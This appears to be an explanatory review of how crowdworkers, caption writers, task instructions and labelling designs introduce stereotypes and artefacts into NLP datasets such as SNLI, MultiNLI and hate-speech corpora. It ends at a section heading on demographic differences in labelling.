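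The lists also depend on the sample. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* repeated the analysis on about a third of SNLI's captions. "Businessmen" and "construction" were still typical of neutral sentences about men, and "husband" was still typical of those about a woman, but "gossip" was no longer among the top words for "women". The broad pattern therefore seems more reliable than any single word.

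### Identity words as label clues

For many ethnic terms, the most strongly associated words were names of other ethnic groups. For example, "African American" in a caption was associated with "caucasian" and "asian" in the workers' sentences. Rudinger and colleagues attribute this largely to workers using a shortcut to write false sentences, replacing the race, ethnicity or nationality given in the caption with another. Workers did the same with gender, which is why "boys" and "girls" appear opposite each other in the table's last column. The repeat analysis found both kinds of swap.

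A worker who changes an Asian woman into a white woman expresses no stereotype about either group, but if workers name an ethnicity mostly when they swap it, the name becomes a clue that the sentence is false. In an invented example, "white woman" appears in 20 false sentences and four others. A model trained only on those sentences would give a new sentence about a white woman an 83% chance of being false, whatever the caption said. It could then label accurate statements false merely because they mention someone's ethnicity.

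Neither analysis measured how well ethnic terms predict the labels in SNLI, so the size of this effect is unknown. The swaps may also hide other associations. If the names of other groups fill most of a top-five list, the list omits stereotypes that rank sixth or seventh, which could be another reason the results for ethnicity looked weak.

### Bias already in the captions

SNLI's writers started from captions that other crowdworkers had written for the Flickr30K photo collection. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, challenged the assumption that those captions describe only what the photos show. One photo shows a blond woman and a bald man looking at each other. Nothing in it indicates who is in charge, but two of its five captions describe her boss scolding or criticising her, and a third describes a manager discussing an employee's performance.

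Van Miltenburg found many such unwarranted inferences. Caption writers guessed people's jobs, goals, ethnicity and relationships, for example by calling adults pictured with children their parents. He collected these cases by browsing, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

He did provide counts for one pattern. He identified 504 photos of white babies, 66 of Asian babies and 36 of black babies among those whose captions mention a baby. Captions mentioned the baby's race or ethnicity in about 1% of the photos of white babies, roughly 5% of those of Asian babies and 11% of those of black babies. The percentages for Asian and black babies rest on three and four photos, and some captions gave the mother's ethnicity instead. Still, the counts suggest that caption writers treated white as the default.

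The pattern also appears in German and Dutch. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, compared English, German and Dutch captions for 1,014 of the photos. German and Dutch workers also marked people who weren't white with words such as "black" or "Asian", and mentioned that someone was white only to contrast them with another person in the photo. They also often assumed that a woman with an infant was its mother. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that the task itself may contribute, because workers who fear that a very general caption will be rejected have to find something to mention, such as a person's ethnicity.

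This selective labelling carries over into SNLI. A writer can swap an ethnicity only if the caption mentions one, and captions mention ethnicity more often for people who aren't white.

### Whether the writing task amplified the stereotypes

Later authors have repeated Rudinger and colleagues' suggestion that SNLI's writing task amplified stereotypes. For example, *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) says the study demonstrated that workers' sentences can amplify stereotypical associations.

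But the study lacks both a matching measurement for the captions and a real-world baseline. "Hairdresser" is associated with women in SNLI, but many hairdressers are women. Showing that the writers exaggerated would require comparing women's share of the hairdressers in their sentences with women's share in the population they had in mind. PMI shows only that a word appears with "woman" more often than chance would predict, which would be true even if the writers had matched or understated the real proportions. Rudinger and colleagues reply in part that a correlation deserves scrutiny even if it exists in the real world, since it may reflect inequality and help to maintain it. That is a reason to worry about the association, but it doesn't show that the writers strengthened it.

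Pairing premise words with hypothesis words does not fully separate the writers' bias from bias in the captions. If captions often place women in hair salons but rarely place men there, writers who mention a hairdresser whenever they read about a salon would create a link between "woman" and "hairdresser" even if they ignored gender. That association would come from the captions or from the photographers' choice of subjects. Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources of bias may be less separate than their names suggest.

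An experiment could separate the effect of writers' stereotypes from that of other differences between captions by giving new writers captions that differed only in the person's gender. If they mentioned gossip more often after reading "a woman sits in a café" than after "a man sits in a café", the difference would have to come from their response to the word "woman". The published word counts don't allow this comparison, because SNLI's captions about women and men differ in many other ways.

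Rudinger and colleagues also trained no model, analysing only the corpus so that their results wouldn't depend on a particular system. They predicted that models trained on the corpus would overgeneralise from its associations, but they did not test whether a model trained on SNLI would inherit the stereotypes, weaken them or strengthen them.

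## Tracing patterns in the data to individual workers

The word counts from SNLI combine the work of its roughly 2,500 writers. They can show that "gossip" is unusually common in sentences about women, but not whether hundreds of people each used the word once or a few people used it repeatedly. Telling the two apart requires a record of who wrote each example, which published datasets often lack. Geva and colleagues obtained such records for three datasets, in two cases from people who had helped build the dataset.

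### Recognising a writer

The three datasets were MultiNLI; OpenBookQA, whose workers wrote multiple-choice questions from scientific facts; and CommonsenseQA, whose workers wrote questions that require everyday knowledge. In the two question datasets, five people wrote more than half of the examples.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Share by the five busiest | Accuracy without writer's identity | Accuracy with it |
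|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |

Geva and colleagues got the accuracy figures by training BERT on each dataset twice, once as usual and once with a code identifying the writer attached to every example. Accuracy was higher with the code on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

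A worker's code probably helps the model interpret the wording. The code alone reveals almost nothing about the label, because MultiNLI's workers wrote one sentence for each label. But if one writer uses "only" mostly in false sentences and another uses it everywhere, a model given the code can treat the word differently for each writer. The code is no use for people who weren't in the training data, as *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found with models that predict how individuals will rate a text.

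Geva and colleagues then trained BERT to identify an example's writer from the example alone, choosing between the dataset's five most prolific writers and "someone else". They measured its performance with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of a person's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to them. The F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for the five CommonsenseQA writers, 0.8 for the most prolific OpenBookQA writer, and below 0.5 for all the MultiNLI writers. Part of the difference may come from the amount of text, since the worker writes only one sentence for a MultiNLI example but a question and several wrong answers for an OpenBookQA example.

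A writer's habits can be hard to detect in a single example but become clearer across many. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who had labelled the same sentence pairs and explained each label. After removing some of the influence of the pair's subject matter, they could identify the annotator from one label and explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they averaged 50 of a person's responses, accuracy rose to 96.4%. One annotator, for example, tended to write the longest explanations, and another most often used the first person and words like "might".

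### Testing on new writers

If a model has learned the habits of particular people, it should do worse on examples by anyone else. Geva and colleagues tested this by removing some writers from the training data and using their examples as the test set. They compared the result with that for a random test set of the same size.

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five held-out groups of less active writers, by between 12 and 23 percentage points. On CommonsenseQA, the changes ranged from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 6.5, and on MultiNLI from a fall of 4.6 to a rise of 2.5. The biggest drop was for a group that wrote about 44 questions, or 0.8% of OpenBookQA, so a single question changes the group's accuracy by more than two points. The fall across all five groups is better evidence than the size of any one drop.

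When the researchers held out the busiest writers one at a time, accuracy fell in only about half of the cases. Some people may write easier questions than others, and easy questions would hide the effect of an unfamiliar style, while hard ones could lower accuracy regardless of style. To separate difficulty from style, they moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training data and removed an equal number of others. Seeing a few examples should help much more if the writer is unfamiliar than if the questions are just hard. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five busiest writers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but barely changed on MultiNLI.

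This is good evidence against difficulty as the main explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of style. CommonsenseQA's most prolific writer produced nearly 1,900 questions and may have returned to the same topics or reused the same answers. That repetition would also help a model trained on some of those questions answer the rest.

Geva and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI largely avoided this problem because it is so large and its workers divided the writing more evenly. Its busiest writer still produced nearly 39,000 examples, about seven times as many as OpenBookQA contains. But without that person's work, a model still has more than 360,000 examples by 379 other writers to learn from. Variety in the rest of the data seems to protect a model better than a low output from each writer does.

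MultiNLI is free only of the habits that differ between writers. It still contains clues that many of its writers left, so a classifier can beat guessing without reading the premise. A test on new writers can't detect these clues if the new writers leave them too, because their examples will be no harder for the model. This limits what requesters can gain from Geva and colleagues' recommendation to use separate writers for training and test sets.

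### Shortcuts in a writing task

Writers differ in effort as well as style. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 Mechanical Turk workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The researchers asked for hard questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone. Workers earned $4 for four questions, which were expected to take 15 minutes. The website recorded their keystrokes and time spent.

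From these records and the finished questions, the researchers measured signs of six possible shortcuts.

| Possible shortcut | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Spending little time | Working time, in some versions relative to the length of the passage |
| Making little effort | Length of the question and its options, and the amount typed |
| Entering the right answer first | Whether the first of the four options was correct |
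| Using the start or end of the passage | Whether the answer matched words in the first or last sentence |
| Repeating oneself | Overlap in wording between a worker's own questions |
| Copying | The longest series of words that a question or option shared, in the same order, with the passage |

The top two are forms of satisficing, the psychologist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a result that is good enough. The next two reflect the availability heuristic, the tendency to use whatever comes to mind most easily. Someone who has just thought of a question already has the right answer in mind but still has to invent the wrong ones. Malaviya and colleagues link repetition and copying to the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to base decisions on similarity.

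None of these signs proves that a worker took a shortcut. A person might think for a long time and then type little, or reuse a question format because it works well. The researchers therefore gave workers two tests of whether they stop to check an answer that feels right. In one question, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. Many people's first thought is that the lamp costs $50, but it costs $25. Among the 49 workers who completed the tests, signs of shortcuts correlated moderately with the scores, and a measure that combined the signs correlated most strongly. For each shortcut, the researchers then kept the version of the sign that best matched the test results. Picking the best of up to four versions with so few people probably makes the link look stronger than it is.

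They next checked how many questions a model could answer with part of the material missing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the model was right 42% of the time without the passage, 59% without the question, and 56% with only the passage's first and last sentences. Many questions could therefore be answered without all the material, even though the instructions had warned against writing such questions.

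Workers who showed the strongest signs of taking shortcuts wrote more of these easy questions. The link was clearest for the availability and representativeness shortcuts and for the combined measure, while time and effort predicted little. Hurrying therefore seems to matter less than copying, repetition and taking the answer from a convenient place. Part of the link is built into the method, because one of the models the researchers used picks the option whose words best match the passage, so it will do well when a worker has copied the answer. The correlations were much weaker for single questions than for each worker's average, so the measures are better for identifying workers to check than questions to delete. Most of the measures also worked on 1,982 questions that other researchers had collected about passages from a wider range of sources.

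Malaviya and colleagues also trained models on questions by the third of workers with the strongest signs of shortcuts and tested them on everyone else's. When they selected these workers using the combined measure, accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.9% after training on the same number of questions by randomly chosen workers. Selecting by copying produced a similar gap, but selecting by repetition produced none. These gaps may overstate the harm to the model, because putting all the shortcut-takers' questions in the training data leaves a test made up of questions by more careful writers, which are harder for any model. The researchers' own reading of the questions supports this explanation. They found that shortcut-takers' questions more often needed only word matching, while the others more often required combining several sentences.

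In Malaviya and colleagues' dataset, models trained on questions from randomly chosen workers did about as well on the remaining workers' questions as models trained on a mixture of everyone's. Malaviya and colleagues say they replicated Geva and colleagues' result, but in most of their comparisons performance drops by less than one percentage point. One likely reason is that they asked workers to write no more than 32 questions each, or under 3% of the dataset, so no single worker's habits could dominate.

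The researchers couldn't find out what prompts workers to take shortcuts. Workers didn't take noticeably more of them when passages were longer or named fewer people and places, or after writing many questions. Pay was the same for everyone, so the study can't show whether paying more would have helped.

Satisficing is also a concern in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often give ratings without having an opinion, just to complete the task. When they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any annotators will flip some close votes, so not all of that change is due to inconsistency.

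### Habits that come from the instructions

Many workers can share a habit because they have all read the same instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. It identified the most common word pattern in the examples in each set of instructions and counted how often workers used it. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 60% of the collected data.

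In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' text than in the instructions, which Parmar and colleagues describe as amplification by crowdworkers. For instance, 4 of the 11 examples for the Quoref dataset asked "What is the name" or something close to it, as did 57% of the training questions. Research on SNLI's stereotypes lacks this kind of before-and-after comparison, but here the instructions provide only a handful of example sentences to compare against. In another of the five datasets, one of seven examples began with "What" and a verb such as "is" or "did", compared with 38% of the training questions. Many English questions start that way, so the workers may not have needed an example to write them.

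Parmar and colleagues reply that workers could have phrased their questions in many other ways. All three examples for one task about the duration of events contained "how long", and so did 88% of the resulting questions, although "for how much time" would have been just as correct. They also had ten graduate students in language technology write questions from the same instructions, with or without the examples. The share of duration questions with "how long" was 68% with examples and 38% without. For Quoref's "What is the name", the figures were 32% and 8%. The group was small and included no crowdworkers, but the experiment is more direct evidence than a resemblance between instructions and data. It also shows that the task itself accounts for part of the pattern, since 38% of the duration questions used "how long" even without examples.

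The effect on models depended on what else was in the training data. On DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers, a model trained only on questions with the common pattern scored 76 out of 100 on such questions and 32 on the rest. After training on all the questions, it scored 76 on those with the pattern and 79 on the rest. Across seven datasets, smaller models trained on all the questions averaged 56 on those with the pattern and 52 on the others, and the gap was narrower for larger models. The models tested, such as T5, are old by current standards.

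Whether a pattern comes from the requester or the worker depends on whether many workers share it. Personal quirks can't explain why so many people phrase their questions in the same way, so the requester's examples are the more likely cause, and hiring more people doesn't reduce these shared patterns. BERT can also distinguish one CommonsenseQA writer from another, but the examples don't account for this because workers on a dataset normally see the same instructions. Requesters still influence personal patterns, because they decide how much one person may write.

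### The missing link to social bias

None of these studies of writers measured social bias. A question that begins with "how long" or copies a phrase from Wikipedia doesn't stereotype anyone. Malaviya and colleagues didn't test whether workers who take shortcuts also write more stereotypes, though they might, since a stereotype is itself a mental shortcut. The workers wrote questions about encyclopedia passages, which gave them much less freedom to invent details about people than SNLI's captions did.

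The closest study of writing is *Social Cues, Social Biases* (Otterbacher, 2018). Otterbacher paid Mechanical Turk workers to describe photos of bartenders, firefighters and police officers. Each job had four photos, one each of a black woman, a black man, a white woman and a white man. The analysis covered 1,260 descriptions by white Americans whose first language was English. It rests on a theory that people describe someone who fits their expectations in general, subjective terms, such as "friendly", and someone who doesn't with concrete details, such as their clothing.

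Some workers also saw three "popular tags", "smile", "strong" and "clever", which Otterbacher had chosen and kept the same for every photo. Without the tags, the only difference in subjective wording was that workers used more of it for white bartenders than for black ones. With the tags, workers also used more subjective words for male bartenders and firefighters than for female ones, and white male workers used more for white men than for anyone else. White female workers showed no such preference for white women.

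This suggests that a requester's design choice can bring out a social bias, and that the effect depends on who is writing. However, the results match the theory less well than Otterbacher says. The theory predicted a gender gap for firefighters and police officers, most of whom are men, but not for bartenders, of whom 56% were women. The gap appeared for firefighters and bartenders but not for police officers. Each combination of job, race and gender also had only one photo, so a difference may be due to that particular photo. The comparison with and without tags avoids this problem because it used the same photos, but Otterbacher analysed the two conditions separately and didn't test whether the gap had grown.

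*How Do We Talk about Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) later used more uniform photos, in which everyone held the same pose and wore a grey T-shirt. Workers' word choices still often varied with the gender and race of the person pictured.

One study of labelling does measure annotators' own stereotypes. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 Americans to rate eight social groups on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, then decide which of 56 social media posts about those groups were hate speech. Participants who rated a group as less intelligent labelled slightly fewer of the posts about it as hate speech. Each extra point on the eight-point intelligence scale went with 3% more posts labelled as hate speech, or about 23% more between the lowest and highest ratings.

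The researchers also trained a classifier on labels from 18 research assistants, whose personal stereotypes they hadn't measured. Instead, they estimated stereotypes from the words that appear near each group's name in Wikipedia. The classifier made more mistakes about groups that these words associated with coldness or incompetence, both by flagging harmless posts and by missing hateful ones. This result links stereotypes in the language to a model's errors, but it can't show that the errors came from the research assistants.

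To connect the two lines of research, a study would need to measure stereotypes in the text of identified writers, preferably by giving them captions that differ only in the person's gender or ethnicity. It would then train one model on text from the writers who stereotyped most and another on the same amount of text from other writers, and test both models for the same stereotypes. If changing everyone's instructions made the difference disappear, the requester would be the more likely source. No study published up to late 2026 appears to have done all this.

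Some of the data and methods needed to trace bias to individual workers already exist. *(Male, Bachelor) and (Female, Ph.D) have different connotations* (2019) describes a dataset of crowdworkers' writing that records each writer's gender, age, ethnicity, education and politics, though these don't reveal what stereotypes a person holds. Researchers can also use influence functions to estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a model's behaviour without retraining it. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), this method outperformed the alternatives at finding labels that the researchers had deliberately changed to favour long or flattering answers. The paper didn't test the method on social bias, and tracing a bias to a person also requires knowing who supplied each label. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that little is known about who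 annotated most of the datasets used to train reward models, which score chatbots' answers.

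## Experiments on who labels and what labellers are told

Researchers give the same texts to similar people under different conditions to learn whether workers would call fewer tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive if they knew more about who wrote them. They also give the same texts to different people to see whether their labels differ. Researchers can randomly assign only the conditions, such as which instructions a worker reads, and not traits such as what the worker believes.

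### Telling workers who wrote the tweet

Sap and colleagues followed their analysis of the Davidson and Founta datasets with an experiment on Mechanical Turk. They took 1,351 tweets from the datasets, with a mix of dialects and toxicity labels, and collected five new judgments per tweet in each of three conditions. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw which dialect an AI system had detected, and a third saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Everyone answered whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table shows the answers for AAE tweets.

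| What workers saw | Workers | Offensive to anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offensive to you: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive to anyone. Only the race information significantly changed how many found it offensive themselves.

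All three groups judged the same tweets, so differences in content can't explain the result, but differences between the groups might. Each condition had its own workers, and Sap and colleagues don't mention assigning them at random. The average worker judged about 60 tweets in the control group and more than 80 in the race condition, so a few unusually lenient people could have moved the percentages. The reported t-test treats answers as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, chance differences in who was recruited are unlikely to explain a fall of nine to twelve percentage points in two separate groups.

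The cause of the fall is less clear, because the primed workers received guidance as well as information. Their instructions said that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples that AAE speakers consider harmless. Workers in the race condition also saw a table of model answers, which marked a Black author's joke about losing a basketball game as not toxic. The same page warned that answers "very different from what we're looking for" might limit how many tasks workers could do later. Even if the control group read that warning too, only the primed workers had a good idea of what the researchers were looking for. A cleaner design would give one group the author's race and another the advice about words.

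Workers may also have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. Someone who finds a tweet offensive may hesitate to say so after reading that its author is probably Black. The results fit this explanation, since naming the author's race changed workers' reports of their own reactions more than naming the dialect did. The results fit equally well with workers being sincerely less offended, because a reader who learns that a familiar slur is a greeting between friends has less reason to take offence.

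About 75% of the workers described themselves as White, so the experiment mostly shows how White workers respond to such information. It doesn't compare them with Black workers. A pool with more AAE speakers might have called fewer of the tweets offensive from the start, leaving less for the priming to change.

The published results also cover only the AAE tweets, although the sample included others. Bias here means a gap between how workers label different dialects, and the experiment shows a change in the labels for only one dialect. If the information made workers more lenient towards all the tweets, the gap might have stayed the same.

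Missing context affects other labels too. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), workers judged online comments with and without the preceding comment. Of the comments they labelled as opposing hate when they could see the preceding one, workers without that context had labelled only 26% the same way, 55% as neutral and 19% as hateful. People who condemn hate speech often repeat its words, so a worker who sees only the reply can easily mistake a critic for an offender.

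### What labellers believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared workers' labels with their opinions in two online studies. In one, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. The posts formed three groups of five, with no overlap: posts expressing prejudice against Black people, posts in African American English (AAE), and posts containing swearwords. The other study resembled an ordinary labelling job, with 173 workers sharing 571 posts. Six people rated each post: two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black workers.

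After rating the 15 posts, participants completed seven attitude scales. The scale for racist beliefs came from the Modern Racism Scale, an established questionnaire whose five statements include "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights". Workers who rated the larger set of posts answered only one question per scale. The table shows how racist beliefs and conservatism related to the ratings. A negative number means people who scored higher on the trait gave lower ratings.

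| Posts and rating | Racist beliefs, 15 posts | Racist beliefs, 571 posts | Conservatism, 15 posts | Conservatism, 571 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black, offensive | -0.51 | -0.13 | -0.37 | none |
| Anti-Black, racist | -0.57 | -0.19 | -0.44 | none |
| AAE, offensive | none | 0.13 (borderline) | none | 0.14 |
| AAE, racist | 0.09 | none | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.21 |

The figures for 15 posts are correlations. The figures for 571 posts are coefficients from a model that adjusts for some workers giving higher ratings than others, so the two sets of figures can't be compared in size. "None" means no statistically significant association.

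The link between racist beliefs and lenient ratings of anti-Black posts is the most solid finding, since it appears in both studies and for both ratings. Part of the link may be true almost by definition, because the scale and the ratings both measure, to some extent, what a person counts as racism. One post reads "Where is white history month?", and a person who thinks that minorities receive more respect than they deserve is unlikely to see that question as racist. The evidence on conservatism is weaker, because its association with ratings of anti-Black posts disappeared in the larger set.

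The findings on AAE are much less secure than the paper's summary implies, partly because the two sets of posts gave different results. With 15 posts, labellers with more racist beliefs gave slightly higher ratings for racism, but their beliefs had no significant link with ratings for offensiveness. With 571 posts, racist beliefs were linked to ratings for offensiveness rather than racism, and that link narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. A correlation of 0.09 is also tiny, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

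Conservatives did rate AAE posts as more offensive and more racist in the larger set, but those posts could contain swearwords and slurs, while the AAE posts in the smaller set had no swearwords. Conservatives also rated swearing unrelated to dialect as more offensive (a correlation of 0.17). Part of their apparent reaction to AAE may therefore be a reaction to vulgar language. The association was strongest for posts containing a reclaimed form of a racial slur, which conservatives were especially likely to call racist.

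The researchers had expected White participants to rate AAE posts as more toxic than Black participants did, but found no significant difference in either study. This casts some doubt on the idea that the bias against AAE comes mainly from having too many White workers. Black participants did find the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive, rating them 3.85 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.59 for White participants.

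Researchers can't assign beliefs at random, so these studies don't show that racist beliefs cause the ratings. Racist beliefs and conservatism were strongly correlated (0.70), and either might be a proxy for something else, such as age or where a person lives. If people with certain opinions label differently, recruiting more of them will change the dataset whatever the cause, provided that the new recruits resemble those in the study. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. Training would help if workers gave lenient ratings because they didn't recognise a racist phrase, but it would do little if they recognised the phrase and agreed with it.

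### How the question is put

A requester can change labels by changing the task design, without changing the workers or telling them anything about the author. This happens even in a task where nobody has reason to take offence. In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023) asked workers to label how neighbouring sentences relate, such as whether the second describes a result of the first or adds a detail. In one version, workers inserted a linking phrase such as "consequently". In the second version, they turned one sentence of the pair into a question answered by the other, such as "What is the result of Caesar being assassinated?" Ten people labelled each of about 1,200 pairs in each version.

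Among labels with at least two votes, the two versions shared at least one for 88% of the pairs but had the same full set for only 6%. Compared with trained annotators, workers gave too many "result" labels in the linking-phrase version and too many "detail" labels in the question version. Separate groups of 199 and 43 workers did the two versions and weren't randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from the people. But Pyatkin and colleagues traced several errors to the task designs. For instance, after a sentence ending "a semiconductor junction is created", many workers inserted "as a result", which fits that sentence but doesn't describe its relation to the next one.

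In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 American workers on Prolific to five screen layouts for labelling hate speech and offensive language. All five groups read the same definitions and labelled the same 3,000 tweets from the Davidson dataset, with three people judging each tweet in each layout. Workers flagged the fewest tweets when both categories appeared on one screen, labelling 26.8% as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. The share labelled hate speech was highest, at 33.5%, when workers checked all their tweets for hate speech before checking any for offensive language, and the share labelled offensive was highest, at 59.0%, when they did the reverse.

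The order of the questions affected the labels when layouts were similar. Workers who began by judging their whole batch for offensiveness flagged 59.0% of the tweets as offensive, compared with 54.4% for those who had already been through the batch looking for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that people tire by the second round. They also cite an earlier experiment with a larger effect, in which workers labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

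Random assignment makes it safe to attribute these differences to the layout. The number of tweets whose label changed because of the layout is harder to judge. Majority labels from different layouts agreed only moderately on hate speech (0.48 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but with three voters per tweet, two groups using the same layout would also have disagreed fairly often. The percentages also combine tweets in all dialects, so they can't show whether a layout affects some speakers more than others.

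Instructions can have a much larger effect on agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 British workers into three groups and gave them 200 tweets on which the original Davidson labellers had split two to one. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second applied detailed criteria and had to disregard their own feelings. The third had the same task as the second but was given only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group.

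With the detailed criteria, two workers gave the same label 94% of the time, compared with 74% when asked for their personal opinion and 73% when given the short definition. The Fleiss' kappa scores, which allow for chance agreement, were 0.78, 0.20 and 0.15 respectively. A short definition, which is roughly what the Davidson labellers had, therefore did no better than asking for opinions. The researchers excluded easy tweets, which exaggerates the disagreement. The experiment also measured only consistency, so if the criteria had treated AAE unfairly, workers who applied them faithfully would have agreed on unfair labels.

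Labellers can also give different answers when asked whether something breaks a rule than when asked about the facts on which the rule depends. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, had 20 workers per condition judge each of 2,000 online comments. Some said whether the comment was obscene, threatening or negative about characteristics such as race. Others read a forum policy banning the same things and said whether the comment broke it. Logically the answers should match, but workers found fewer violations when asked whether the rule was broken. The average gap was under eight percentage points for comments and between 15 and 20 for photos of school meals and pet dogs. Telling the workers who judged the facts what their judgments were for did not remove the gap.

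Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. They filled their conditions in successive batches and barred workers from doing more than one. This is weaker than random assignment, but the difference remained after they controlled for demographics. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) used a still weaker design. Workers first sorted 15 tweets into hate speech or not, then sorted 15 different tweets by type of hate speech, so any change could come from the categories, from practice or from the tweets.

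In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to rate posts about immigration, religion or gender that sounded innocuous but echoed hostile rhetoric. Before starting, 60 of them discussed a related situation with a chatbot, which turned their answers into a short personal narrative that they could reread while labelling. This group's ratings averaged 3.12 on a five-point scale of harm, compared with 2.78 for the 44 who went straight to the task. Recruiting people with direct experience of the subject made no detectable difference to the harm ratings.

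Agreement among workers fell from an already very low 0.11 to 0.07. For posts about gender, the average hardly changed while disagreement rose, because people changed their minds in opposite directions. The researchers argue that workers who were just trying to please them would have agreed more. But the conversation invited workers to draw on their own lives, which differ, so those who did this to please the researchers would also have disagreed more. The study is preliminary. It used only 30 artificial posts, and more than half of its participants were in the immigration group.

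### Whether a changed label is a corrected one

Telling workers about an author lowered their ratings of AAE tweets, and asking workers about themselves raised their ratings of veiled hostility. Each change might be an improvement, but judging that requires some idea of the right answer. According to Kern and colleagues, differences between layouts are errors if every tweet has a true label, but if the labels from each layout are equally valid, the researcher has changed what the dataset measures.

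Researchers known as perspectivists hold that people in different social positions can legitimately read the same text differently. On this view, a worker who reports being offended can't be wrong about that. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed therefore count the fall in agreement as a success. But disagreement can also come from carelessness, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, and if no answer is wrong, it is hard to tell a dissenting opinion from a mistake.

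Other researchers treat existing labels as mistakes to correct. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) had annotators relabel a hate speech dataset using the United Nations definition and, as supporting evidence, other posts by the same person. Their agreement was 0.52, compared with 0.68 and 0.71 for two other tasks, so even with a better definition and more context, there was still considerable doubt about what the corrected labels should be. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) takes a middle position, that experts can disagree even when applying criminal law, but some messages are clearly hateful and others clearly harmless.

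Röttger and colleagues argue that whether a label can be wrong depends on the dataset's purpose. A survey of opinion has no wrong answers, but a company that wants to enforce a policy can call a label wrong if it misapplies the policy. This makes it possible to correct labels, but the dispute is then about the policy, and the people who write it may overlook those it affects. Balagopalan and colleagues would add that workers must judge directly whether the policy has been violated, because a system meant to imitate human judgment should learn from judgments rather than lists of facts.

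The two questions in the priming experiment call for different answers. Taken literally, "Could this be offensive to anyone?" is almost a question of fact, and the answer is yes if a single person would object. Learning the race of the tweet's author doesn't make such a person less likely to exist, so the fall from 42.5% to 30.1% can't be a simple correction. Workers presumably took the question to mean whether a reasonable person would object, which depends partly on what the author meant. Even if offence is subjective, workers can be wrong about the author's meaning, for example by taking a greeting for an insult.

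To test whether priming corrects labels, researchers could ask AAE speakers which tweets are insults and which are friendly, then check how priming changes workers' ratings of each kind. If primed workers became more lenient only towards the friendly tweets, they would have understood the language better. If they also began to excuse real insults, they would have lowered their standards for one group of authors, leaving the Black people those authors insulted with less protection.

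Researchers can also test for bias without deciding which messages are truly offensive. They could write the same message in AAE and in another dialect, have AAE speakers confirm that the meaning and tone match, and randomly show each worker one version. If workers called the AAE version offensive more often, the dialect would be the cause. Justifying those labels would mean arguing that the dialect itself is offensive, which is the prejudice the test is meant to detect.

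## How much of labelling disagreement demographics explain

Some datasets record each annotator's age, gender or race along with their labels, so researchers can check whether groups label differently without running a new experiment. Some analyses find clear differences between groups and others find almost none, in one case using the same data. Most of this apparent conflict comes from confusing whether groups differ on average with whether knowing a person's group helps predict that person's labels.

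### Analyses that find group differences

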